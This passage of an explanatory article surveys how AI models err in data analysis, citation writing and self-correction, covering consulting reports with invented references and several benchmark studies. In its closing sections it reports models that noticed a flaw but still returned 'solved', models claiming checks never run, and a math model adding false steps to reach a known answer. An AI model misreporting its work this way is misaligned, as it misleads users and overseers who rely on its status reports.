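Much of the models' difficulty was in deciding what to look for. On the questions about effects, they scored 51.0% when the wording named the statistical pattern and 32.8% when it described a business concern. When Jia and colleagues supplied summaries and fitted curves for every variable, the overall score on the effects questions rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, but scores on the questions about faulty data barely changed.

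*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model receives a synthetic dataset, a system for running code and a story that describes how the variables affect one another. Some of the questions cannot be answered from the information given, and the correct response is to decline. For example, if the stone sizes were deleted from the kidney stone records, no program could work out which operation is better.

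On an exam modelled on real datasets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of the 34 questions with a simple right or wrong answer in all three runs, compared with 71% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On a harder exam with 97 such questions, the figures were 87% and 64%. Every model could work out what affects what from the story it was given. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could reveal an effect when they could not. Some models that solved nearly all the answerable questions declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

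These false claims usually involved what economists call an instrument. In one of the stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy can help economists estimate the effect of irrigation on the farms that respond to it, but estimating the average effect on all farms requires further assumptions. Many working economists would make those assumptions, so this is a less basic mistake than ignoring stone size.

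Every model was weakest at quantifying uncertainty. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow, which would lead a reader to trust the estimate too much.

In all of these tests, the model receives a finished dataset. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents must instead choose which observations and experiments to collect, within a fixed budget, to find the causes of an outcome. They interpreted their evidence well but gathered poor evidence. A useful experiment varies one possible cause while holding the others fixed, and later analysis cannot fully make up for not having run it.

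### Whether there is one right answer

SDABench accepts one answer per question, but competent analysts often disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 29 teams of researchers studied whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with four models from 2025, which produced 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the one on red cards. The prompts specified the question and the quantity to estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, audited the analyses and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. Its approval does not prove that the others were sound. Those analyses still disagreed, though a different answer is not always an error. In data from American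 election surveys, they differed even on the direction of the effect, depending on choices such as which other variables to include and which years to combine. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged the model to search for support than when it described the hypothesis as implausible.

SDABench limits this problem by asking narrow questions, and its researchers removed ambiguous ones. Its synthetic data also help because the true effect is known, but the paper acknowledges that such data may lack the hidden influences and measurement faults of real experiments. On the real datasets, the three models whose results the paper plots did badly on roughly the same types of question. But familiar variable names helped them with mechanistic questions, so part of that score may reflect memory. In pilot runs of the red-card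 study, some models likewise recalled the published finding instead of analysing the data. A model that adjusts for stone size in the kidney stone table may also just be recognising a textbook example.

The effect of using models to build a test is harder to assess. GPT-4o proposed SDABench's scenarios and graded answers that simpler methods could not, and GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, had the highest open-ended score. That could be a coincidence. GPT-5.4 mini scored well below several rivals, so OpenAI's models show no sign of a general advantage. Zhang and colleagues checked for such an effect because Claude models had built their reference designs. Without the two Claude models they tested, the gain from supplying the right design was smaller but still large (from 9.3% to 39.4%). On the last two studies they added, however, only the Claude models gained anything. Those models may be better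 analysts, or they may share conventions with the models that built the reference designs.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared repeated analyses of a single dataset and found that results varied even with identical settings. It recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. Doing so might not have exposed the error in the estimate of 5.075, because models from two companies agreed on it.

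## Consulting reports with invented sources

Readers can rarely rerun a consulting report's analysis, so they rely partly on the sources it cites. Between 2024 and 2026, three of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, sold or published reports citing sources that do not exist or do not contain what the reports attribute to them. Deloitte has admitted that its staff used language models on references. For KPMG and PwC, the evidence that AI caused the errors comes mainly from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations.

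### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte under a A$440,000 contract to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who miss obligations attached to their benefits. The department published the final report in July 2025. Newsday (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors in it and alerted the media. According to Accounting Times, he had found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues.

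On 22 August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of faulty references in Deloitte's report, in an enquiry the department later released. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, but Crawford confirmed that neither exists. A law journal article by Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real, but Deloitte gave it the wrong title and cited it in support of modular software design, when Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, also mention a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

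Deloitte explained the cause in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. At the end of the project, its staff had used AI tools for two publishing tasks. They had the tools "complete and format citations" to a style guide, using a source list and draft citations, and shorten an existing summary of the court case. The tools were ChatGPT and an in-house system running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both already old models at the time. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

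The client had approved AI for analysing program code, but not for these tasks. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the client of the cause. The client's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had mentioned only badly transcribed references, never AI, and demanded the last instalment back. Deloitte returned it. Finance officials told a Senate hearing in October that the refund was A$97,587, or 22% of the contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release by the Australian Greens (2025), a political party. A week later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that it had not followed its own review procedures.

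The corrected report, published on 3 October, omitted more than a dozen of the original references and footnotes. Deloitte's list of changes includes a new disclosure about the AI tool for analysing code, but none about the tools that caused the citation errors. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page lists further corrections dated 3 February 2026.

Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. This is plausible for the analysis of the code, which did not depend on law books. But any legal point for which the report cited only a non-existent book had no support.

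### Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador

The same defence is harder to accept in the Canadian case. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page plan to address its shortage of nurses and doctors, and released it in May 2025. In November, the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited made-up papers, some to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Paoli (2025) describes the findings in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. The plan credited real researchers with papers they had not written, and some of those listed as co-authors said they had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, found her name on a non-existent paper with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with.

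Deloitte Canada said that AI had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" but had not written the report. The firm promised corrections and stood by its recommendations. When Paoli wrote, there was no public information about a refund.

### KPMG's and PwC's publications

KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025 to present its annual study of customer experience. The report, which had no single client, describes how companies and public bodies around the world use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. GPTZero found it through an automated search for suspicious citations. According to Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026), UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and Britain's National Health Service then told the *Financial Times* that the descriptions of their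 AI use were wrong. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an investigation.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* counts only five accurate references among KPMG's 45. Of the other 40, GPTZero matched 28 to a probable real source despite paraphrased titles or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. The case studies were often worse than the references. One describes AI agents at a Japanese railway company, but the best match for its source is a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

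In a later instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the reports were marketing material intended to help partners win consulting work. GPTZero classed four references as fake, including a study of air quality in Riyadh that it could not find in the journal named. One report promotes a PwC system called Citizen Pulse and claims that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it, but none of the sources cited for this claim mention the system. This is weaker evidence against the claim than the denials in the KPMG case, because a government could use a system without announcing it, and PwC's Australian firm did once run surveys under the same name.

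TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* reports PwC's statement that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". Neither this statement nor KPMG's withdrawal is an admission of using AI. GPTZero's text detector put the chance that AI wrote the whole Citizen Pulse report at 84%, but the detector is a commercial product and the text's real origin is unknown. A link in another PwC report is firmer evidence because it contains a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, but it shows only that someone used ChatGPT to find a source, not that ChatGPT wrote the report. PwC's reports also have missing footnotes and duplicated paragraphs, which GPTZero itself attributes to people. The Decoder likewise treats whether AI was really the problem as a separate question.

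Other firms have had similar problems. According to Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, EY withdrew a report before PwC's came to light, and Accenture was accused in November 2026 of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

### How a model completes a reference

A reference lists an author, title, publisher, year and page numbers in a fixed form. A model that writes one without looking it up fills each position with text that is likely to go there, given the subject and the other details. An expert's name is likely to appear in a reference about that expert's subject, which helps explain why models so often attribute invented works to real researchers.

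Crawford had written a real book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, and blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books. Both invented titles begin with "The Rule of Law and". A draft may have cited one of the blog posts incompletely, and the model, told to complete the citation, may have added a publisher and page numbers. Deloitte has not published the drafts, so this is a guess, but it would explain how a formatting task could produce a reference to a nonexistent book. When told to complete a citation, a model can look up the missing details in a database or generate them. The same problem can produce false citations in mathematical proofs.

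Newer models can search the web, which helps but does not solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on, using 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The set included famous papers, rarely cited papers, and papers from 2025 or 2026, most of them too recent for the models to have learned about in training. Each model received a paper's title and first author and had to return an entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. A program compared nine fields of each entry, such as the year, journal and page numbers, with bibliographic records. Another model judged the 6% of fields that the program could not settle.

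The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Most errors were omissions, with 10.1% of fields missing and 1.8% fabricated. The models got 92.7% of fields right for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones. They searched for nearly all of the recent papers, so they usually went wrong in finding the right record or copying from it. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93% for famous papers to 41% for recent ones.

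The scoring is too strict about titles, since a slightly different one could count as an error even if a reader would easily find the paper. But it counted the author field as right if the first author's surname matched, which is too lenient because the prompt had already supplied that name. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname, accuracy on that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

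Every paper in the test exists, so the results do not measure how often a model invents a whole work. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier studies, mostly of models without search, in which models hallucinated 14% to 95% of references. The range is wide partly because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions.

Fetching a paper's citation details from a database is more reliable than having a model write them. In one version of the test, a program retrieved each paper's record and the model revised its entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. The set-up favoured this method, because the program already had the web address or identifier of most papers, and the answer key came partly from the same retrieval tool. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find each paper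 before requesting its record, about 70% of their entries were fully correct.

### What a lookup catches

A search of the publisher's catalogue would have shown that the two Crawford books were not in it. The citation for the Adams article gave a volume and page number, so anyone could have opened that issue and seen that the article was not there. These checks take a few minutes each and require no legal knowledge. Deloitte's reviewers evidently did not check every reference this way, and the invented ones looked normal.

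Rudge knew his colleagues' work, so he did not need a catalogue to become suspicious. Tomblin Murphy knew what she had written and with whom. The client did not raise the problem in either of Deloitte's cases, and the Canadian plan had been public for six months before the *Independent* published its findings. Expert readers can also miss invented references. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found hallucinated citations in conference papers that had passed peer review.

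GPTZero's citation checker searches the web and academic databases for each cited work. The company claims that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It acknowledges a higher rate of false alarms, because the tool flags anything it cannot verify online, but gives no figure. A flagged citation may therefore be real, and is worth searching for by hand.

A lookup cannot show whether a source supports the claim attached to it. GPTZero assessed this separately for the 33 KPMG references that it could match to a probable source. Comparing its two sets of verdicts gives these counts:

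| Verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure, usually because the title is wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination, usually with several details wrong | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five references that passed as real fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 "hallucinations" led to a source that did. The sample is small, and the verdicts come from one company, which had to guess at the sources it judged. One of the failures may just be a misplaced footnote. Still, a reviewer who deleted every badly formed reference and kept the rest would have removed some sound evidence and left false claims in place.

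The reference for UBS gives the correct title of a real magazine article about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform, so a search for the title finds it. But the article does not describe AI agents, and UBS disputed what KPMG wrote. Reports can also cite real sources for wrong numbers. One PwC report cites the International Energy Agency for 13 million public charging points in China, but the agency's publication gives 3.58 million.

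Searching a source for a keyword can mislead. KPMG's case study of the Dutch telecoms company KPN is about AI agents, and its source contains the word "agents", but those agents are people. Claims without a reference can't be checked by looking up a source. For example, KPMG wrote that Emirates has a chatbot named Sara that can change passengers' flights. According to GPTZero, Sara is a robot that the airline introduced in 2023, and it cannot change bookings.

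## Asking a model to correct its own answer

Most steps of a calculation, unlike a citation, can't be checked by looking up a source. The easiest way to check them is to ask the model that wrote the answer to review it. Researchers have tested this with many variations on one experiment, in which a model answers a question, is told to review its answer, and then keeps or changes it. They compare the model's accuracy before and after the review.

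### Early gains relied on the answer key

Two early papers reported large gains from asking a model to review its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that these gains depended on the answer key. In both papers, a program compared each answer with the key and stopped the review once the answer was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer, but it got another try at every wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

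Guessing could explain most of the second gain. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who learns that an answer is wrong and gets two guesses at the other four will find the correct answer half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues then withheld the answer key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

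| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

When asked to review its answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the request for a review pushed the model towards picking a different option.

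The wording of the review request greatly affected accuracy. Llama 2 scored 62.0% on GSM8K before review, and 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0% after one review with three different wordings. A poor prompt can therefore account for much of the drop, but accuracy fell with all three.

Huang and colleagues also found problems with other comparisons. In one earlier paper, models had to write a text that included a list of given concepts, and the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When the first prompt included the better explanation, the first attempt scored 81.8% and the review lowered the score to 75.1%. One round of review also takes three calls to the model. Using three calls instead to generate separate answers and take a majority vote raised an early GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

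*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or had been trained for it at large scale. It also worked on a few tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately, such as a list of names. According to the survey, the main difficulty is producing the feedback rather than using it.

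### What a review does to accuracy

A review has two effects, and simple arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *c* the share of right answers that the review keeps, and *s* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The accuracy after one review is

*ac* + (1 − *a*)*s*

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that get corrected. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right before the review. If the review keeps 95% of the right answers and corrects 10% of the wrong ones, it spoils 3.5 answers and corrects 3, so accuracy falls to 69.5%. If it keeps 98% and corrects 20%, it spoils 1.4 and corrects 6, so accuracy rises to 74.6%.

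When a review is repeated, accuracy settles at the level where each pass corrects as many answers as it spoils. Setting the new accuracy equal to the old one gives *a* = *s* / (1 − *c* + *s*), where *c* is the share of correct answers that stay correct and *s* is the share of wrong answers that get corrected. Accuracy approaches 66.7% if the first review is repeated and 90.9% if the second is.

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy, so even a good review can lower the accuracy of a model that starts above the limit. At a starting accuracy of 95%, the second review would spoil 1.9 answers in 100 and repair only 1. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair, so its review must also spoil fewer right ones to raise accuracy.

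Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, develop the same formula into a theory of repeated correction. They show that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by *c* − *s*. For the second review this factor is 0.78, so five rounds would bring accuracy from 70% to about 85%. They measured *c* and *s* from a single round with eight models, the strongest of them GPT-4 Turbo, and the predicted curves closely followed the actual accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value. (Their "review" consisted of asking the question again with the previous answer in view.)

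The limit depends on *c* and *s* staying constant, which is doubtful over many rounds if some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 40% chance of being fixed in each round and the other half have none. The first round fixes 20% of the wrong answers, but the second fixes only 15% of those that remain, because errors that can't be fixed now make up a larger share. Yang and colleagues found the two rates stable enough in their tests, but they tested few tasks that need many steps of reasoning.

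### The experiment with newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the experiment with newer models and published how many answers changed in each direction. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts. "SAT" is a logic puzzle in which the model must make each variable true or false so that a long formula is true. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the figures are for its open-ended questions. The questions from Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice.

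| Test | Model | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Right answers kept, *c* (%) | Wrong answers fixed, *s* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 100 | 74 |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 68 |
| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 | 31.9 | 76 | 14 |
| BBEH | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 93 | 22 |
| BBEH | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9 | 82.3 | 99.5 | 9 |
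| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 23 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 73 | 16 |

Reviews worked best on SAT, where the models lost almost no right answers. Finding a solution there is hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task are to check, and the gains were larger on tasks rated easier to check. The solution to an equation would presumably be easy to check, because a model can put it back into the equation, but a choice between two ways of comparing kidney stone operations would not be.

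When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, it kept 23% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. These rates are so close that the review was little more than a fresh attempt. Accuracy rose because the model had few right answers to lose, but the rise was not statistically significant.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the test, almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one on BBEH, but it corrected only about one in eleven wrong answers. These results are better than those of 2023, and the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is no longer accurate as a general statement. Their objection about the extra calls that reviews require still stands, because Stav and colleagues did not compare reviews with a majority vote over the same number of calls.

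### The same error in the model's text and in a user's

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't, or because it can but doesn't. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by putting identical errors in a user's message and in the model's own reply. The simplest example gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but when the model's own reply began with the 3, it ended the reply there. Other errors came from longer solutions to mathematical problems.

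Tsui uses the term "blind spot" for the gap between how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's text and how often it does so when the error is in its own. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second rate to the first, so a model with rates of 55.6% and 36.3% has a blind spot of 35%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

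Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could fix many of these errors but usually didn't without it. The addition raised DeepSeek-V3's share of correct answers from 57% to 90%, almost matching DeepSeek-R1, a version that its developer had trained to reason at length.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. After training on only 5,306 examples of this kind, Llama 3.1-8B's blind spot was 76% smaller.

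Every problem in this test contained an error, so the word "Wait" could not make a right answer wrong. In ordinary use, a model would also reconsider correct steps. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured the effect of expressed doubt on four small models. The models solved mathematical problems and stated their confidence after each step, and Theron replaced the stated figure at selected steps before letting the model continue. At a model's first error, a figure of 10% led to a right final answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than a figure of 95%. At correct steps, the lower figure reduced the success rate by up to 22.8 points. In the formula, expressing doubt raises *s* but lowers *c*.

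Doubt is thus useful only when directed at errors, and the models' own confidence barely indicated where they were. Confidence at the first error averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. It fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of these errors in Llama 3.1-8B, and at fewer than 2% in the other three models.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Tsui. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they report "robust" correction of planted errors. They let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and then let the first model continue. In one solution, the inserted error changed the overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then pointed out that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected itself.

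The scores on GSM8K show how far "robust" applies:

| Model | Without a planted error (%) | With a planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are both reasoning models, but only R1 recovered almost completely. The two models without reasoning training lost more than half of their right answers. These results agree with Tsui's more than the papers' titles suggest. Most models can correct such errors some of the time, and training in long reasoning makes them do so far more often.

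Both experiments probably make correction look easier than it is, because a planted error is usually one the model would not have made itself. If the model redoes that step, it is likely to get it right. An error the model made itself was a likely output to begin with, so the model may well repeat it when it redoes the step.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. In 55% to 78% of attempts at GSM8K problems, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right. The models explicitly corrected the planted error in fewer than 6% of attempts.

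This silent recovery almost disappeared when the models made the errors themselves. The weakest of the three reached a wrong result in its reasoning on 17.5% of the GSM8K problems. It still gave the right answer on about one in nine of those (1.9% of all the problems), and the other models did no better. Tsui also showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as part of a user's message, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Pasting an answer into a new conversation as someone else's work may therefore help a little, but it won't expose most of the errors. A review by a different model has a better chance of finding them where the two models make different mistakes.

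### Finding the faulty step

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* showed that a faulty step is hard for a model to find even with a correct solution for comparison. GPT-4o picked the first faulty step in 54% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, and in 64% when it also had a correct solution. On harder problems, the figures were 39% and 44%. Picking a step at random would have succeeded 18% of the time on the grade-school problems and 10% on the harder ones, so the title is too strong, but the results are still poor for a model that can check each step against a correct solution.

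Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically to solve mathematical problems, did worse with the solution than without it (30% versus 45% on the grade-school problems). When asked to correct a student's solution, it often left the first error in place and added false steps to reach the known answer. It could solve the same step correctly when given only the problem. Across all the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the error in someone else's attempt.

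The correct solution often took a different route from the faulty one, which was part of the difficulty. Most models improved when they first rewrote the faulty solution with as few changes as possible and then compared the two versions. On the harder problems, this raised Llama 3.1-405B from 40% to 48%.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* presents a method for helping models locate errors in their own work. The model writes one complete step at a time, and a program numbers the steps. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first faulty step, the program deletes everything from that step on, and the model continues from there. The paper reports gains of 20% to 40% when an answer key determined which answers needed correction. Huang and colleagues had criticised this use of an answer key. When the models had to judge their own answers, the method still did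 more good than harm, but the gain was smaller.

### Training a model to check itself

Kamoi and colleagues had named large-scale training as one condition for successful self-correction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models purely to judge their own answers. Each model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program marked them by their final answers, and the model earned a reward for correctly judging whether a solution was right. Half of the training examples were right and half wrong, so that a model could not earn high rewards by always giving the same verdict.

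The researchers compared these models with copies they trained to solve the same problems. The table shows how often each version correctly judged solutions by another model.

| Model | Before training (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge solutions. This is true of the two smaller models, but the largest became almost as good a judge by learning to solve problems as by learning to judge solutions. The conclusion may therefore not extend to models much larger than these.

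Learning to judge also made the models better at solving. On six mathematical tests, the judges' average scores were within two points of the solvers' (higher for the two smaller models and slightly lower for the largest). The judges' solutions were shorter, and the largest judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the largest solver. But a judge that is right 62% to 70% of the time is still too unreliable to approve an important calculation. The training also used problems with known answers, which are harder to find for data analyses or research.

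### Signals inside the model

The numbers a model computes internally may predict its errors better than its stated confidence does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether a solution was wrong. They scored the probe by the chance that it rates a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. In a small Qwen model, the probe scored 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, that confidence averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

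Yuan and colleagues interpret this as awareness that the model conceals. A simpler explanation is that the probe is detecting hard problems, on which errors are more common. It already scored 0.79 after the first step of a solution, often before any error could have occurred. To rule this out, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones scored as moderately riskier in three models and slightly riskier in a fourth. The researchers found no difference in the one reasoning model they tested, though only 14 problems were suitable for the comparison.

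Attempts to use the signal also suggest that problem difficulty explains much of the signal. When the probe chose among 12 solutions to each problem, 62% of its choices were right, about the same as for random choice in most of the trials, while a majority vote reached 75%. A probe that could tell right solutions from wrong ones should have done much better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another kind of model. Once the analysis accounted for each question's difficulty, the internal signal added little to predictions across questions, but it still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

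Yuan and colleagues also failed to improve the model's reasoning by altering its internal numbers or having it retry. Telling the small Qwen model to retry only the answers that were actually wrong raised accuracy from 60% to 61%. Phan and colleagues had more success. They calculated the average difference between reasoning models' internal states in runs where the models recovered from a planted error and in ordinary runs. Adding this difference to the internal states during new runs made the models better at identifying errors. Users of commercial models can't do this because they don't have access to the models' internals.

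### What holds for models that reason at length

Training models to reason at length has nearly removed the gap between how often they correct errors in their own text and how often they correct errors in a user's. Tsui found almost no gap in most reasoning models, and in a few cases the models corrected their own errors more often.

Errors that are still present when a model reaches an answer remain hard to fix. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the checks that eight reasoning models made after writing down a first possible answer. It classed more than 90% of these checks as confirming the existing answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The second figure understates how often checking fixes a wrong answer, because it also counts checks of right answers. If 80% of the first answers were right, a rate of 2% would mean that one in ten checks of a wrong answer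 fixed it, similar to the result for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on BBEH. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking could have helped more.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 made after answering. These checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing their format. The same model recovered from most of the planted errors, so success with planted errors is a poor guide to how often a model will find its own.

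A low rate of repair can still add up over many rounds. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, applied the same two-rate formula to a small reasoning model made from R1. The model had failed 9 of 60 problems from a mathematics competition, even with a majority vote over 128 attempts. The researchers let it check and revise its solutions over many rounds, in several independent runs, and then took a vote. It solved five of the nine, one of which took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens.

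Taking a vote across several runs can produce the right answer even if each run changes right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrects wrong ones, because the wrong votes tend to be split among different answers. This advantage disappears when a problem has one wrong answer that many runs reach. Voting is also harder to use for a report or a data analysis, where two correct versions may differ in many details.

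Outside checks also help while a model is still reasoning. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a lightweight checker looked for inconsistencies as the model worked and reported them to it. Among originally wrong answers in which the checker found a problem, the model corrected 21% to 51%. The checker can't help with errors that create no inconsistency it can test.

The newest models can detect a flaw in a problem and still report the problem as solved. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 impossible mechanics problems, along with a solvable version of each. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, together failed to reject them in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the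 reply mentioned the flaw, solved a corrected problem instead, and still gave the status "solved".

One of the problems describes a beam that rests on a surface. The forces lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem also gives a gauge reading that puts this end 2.84 mm lower than before. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest, set it aside and solved the problem without it. An engineer who read the whole reply would have learned of the contradiction, but a program that read only the status would not. (This differs from claiming a check that never took place, which models also do.)

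Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Of the four models they retested, three then rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, and three solved fewer of the valid ones.

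## Using one model to check another

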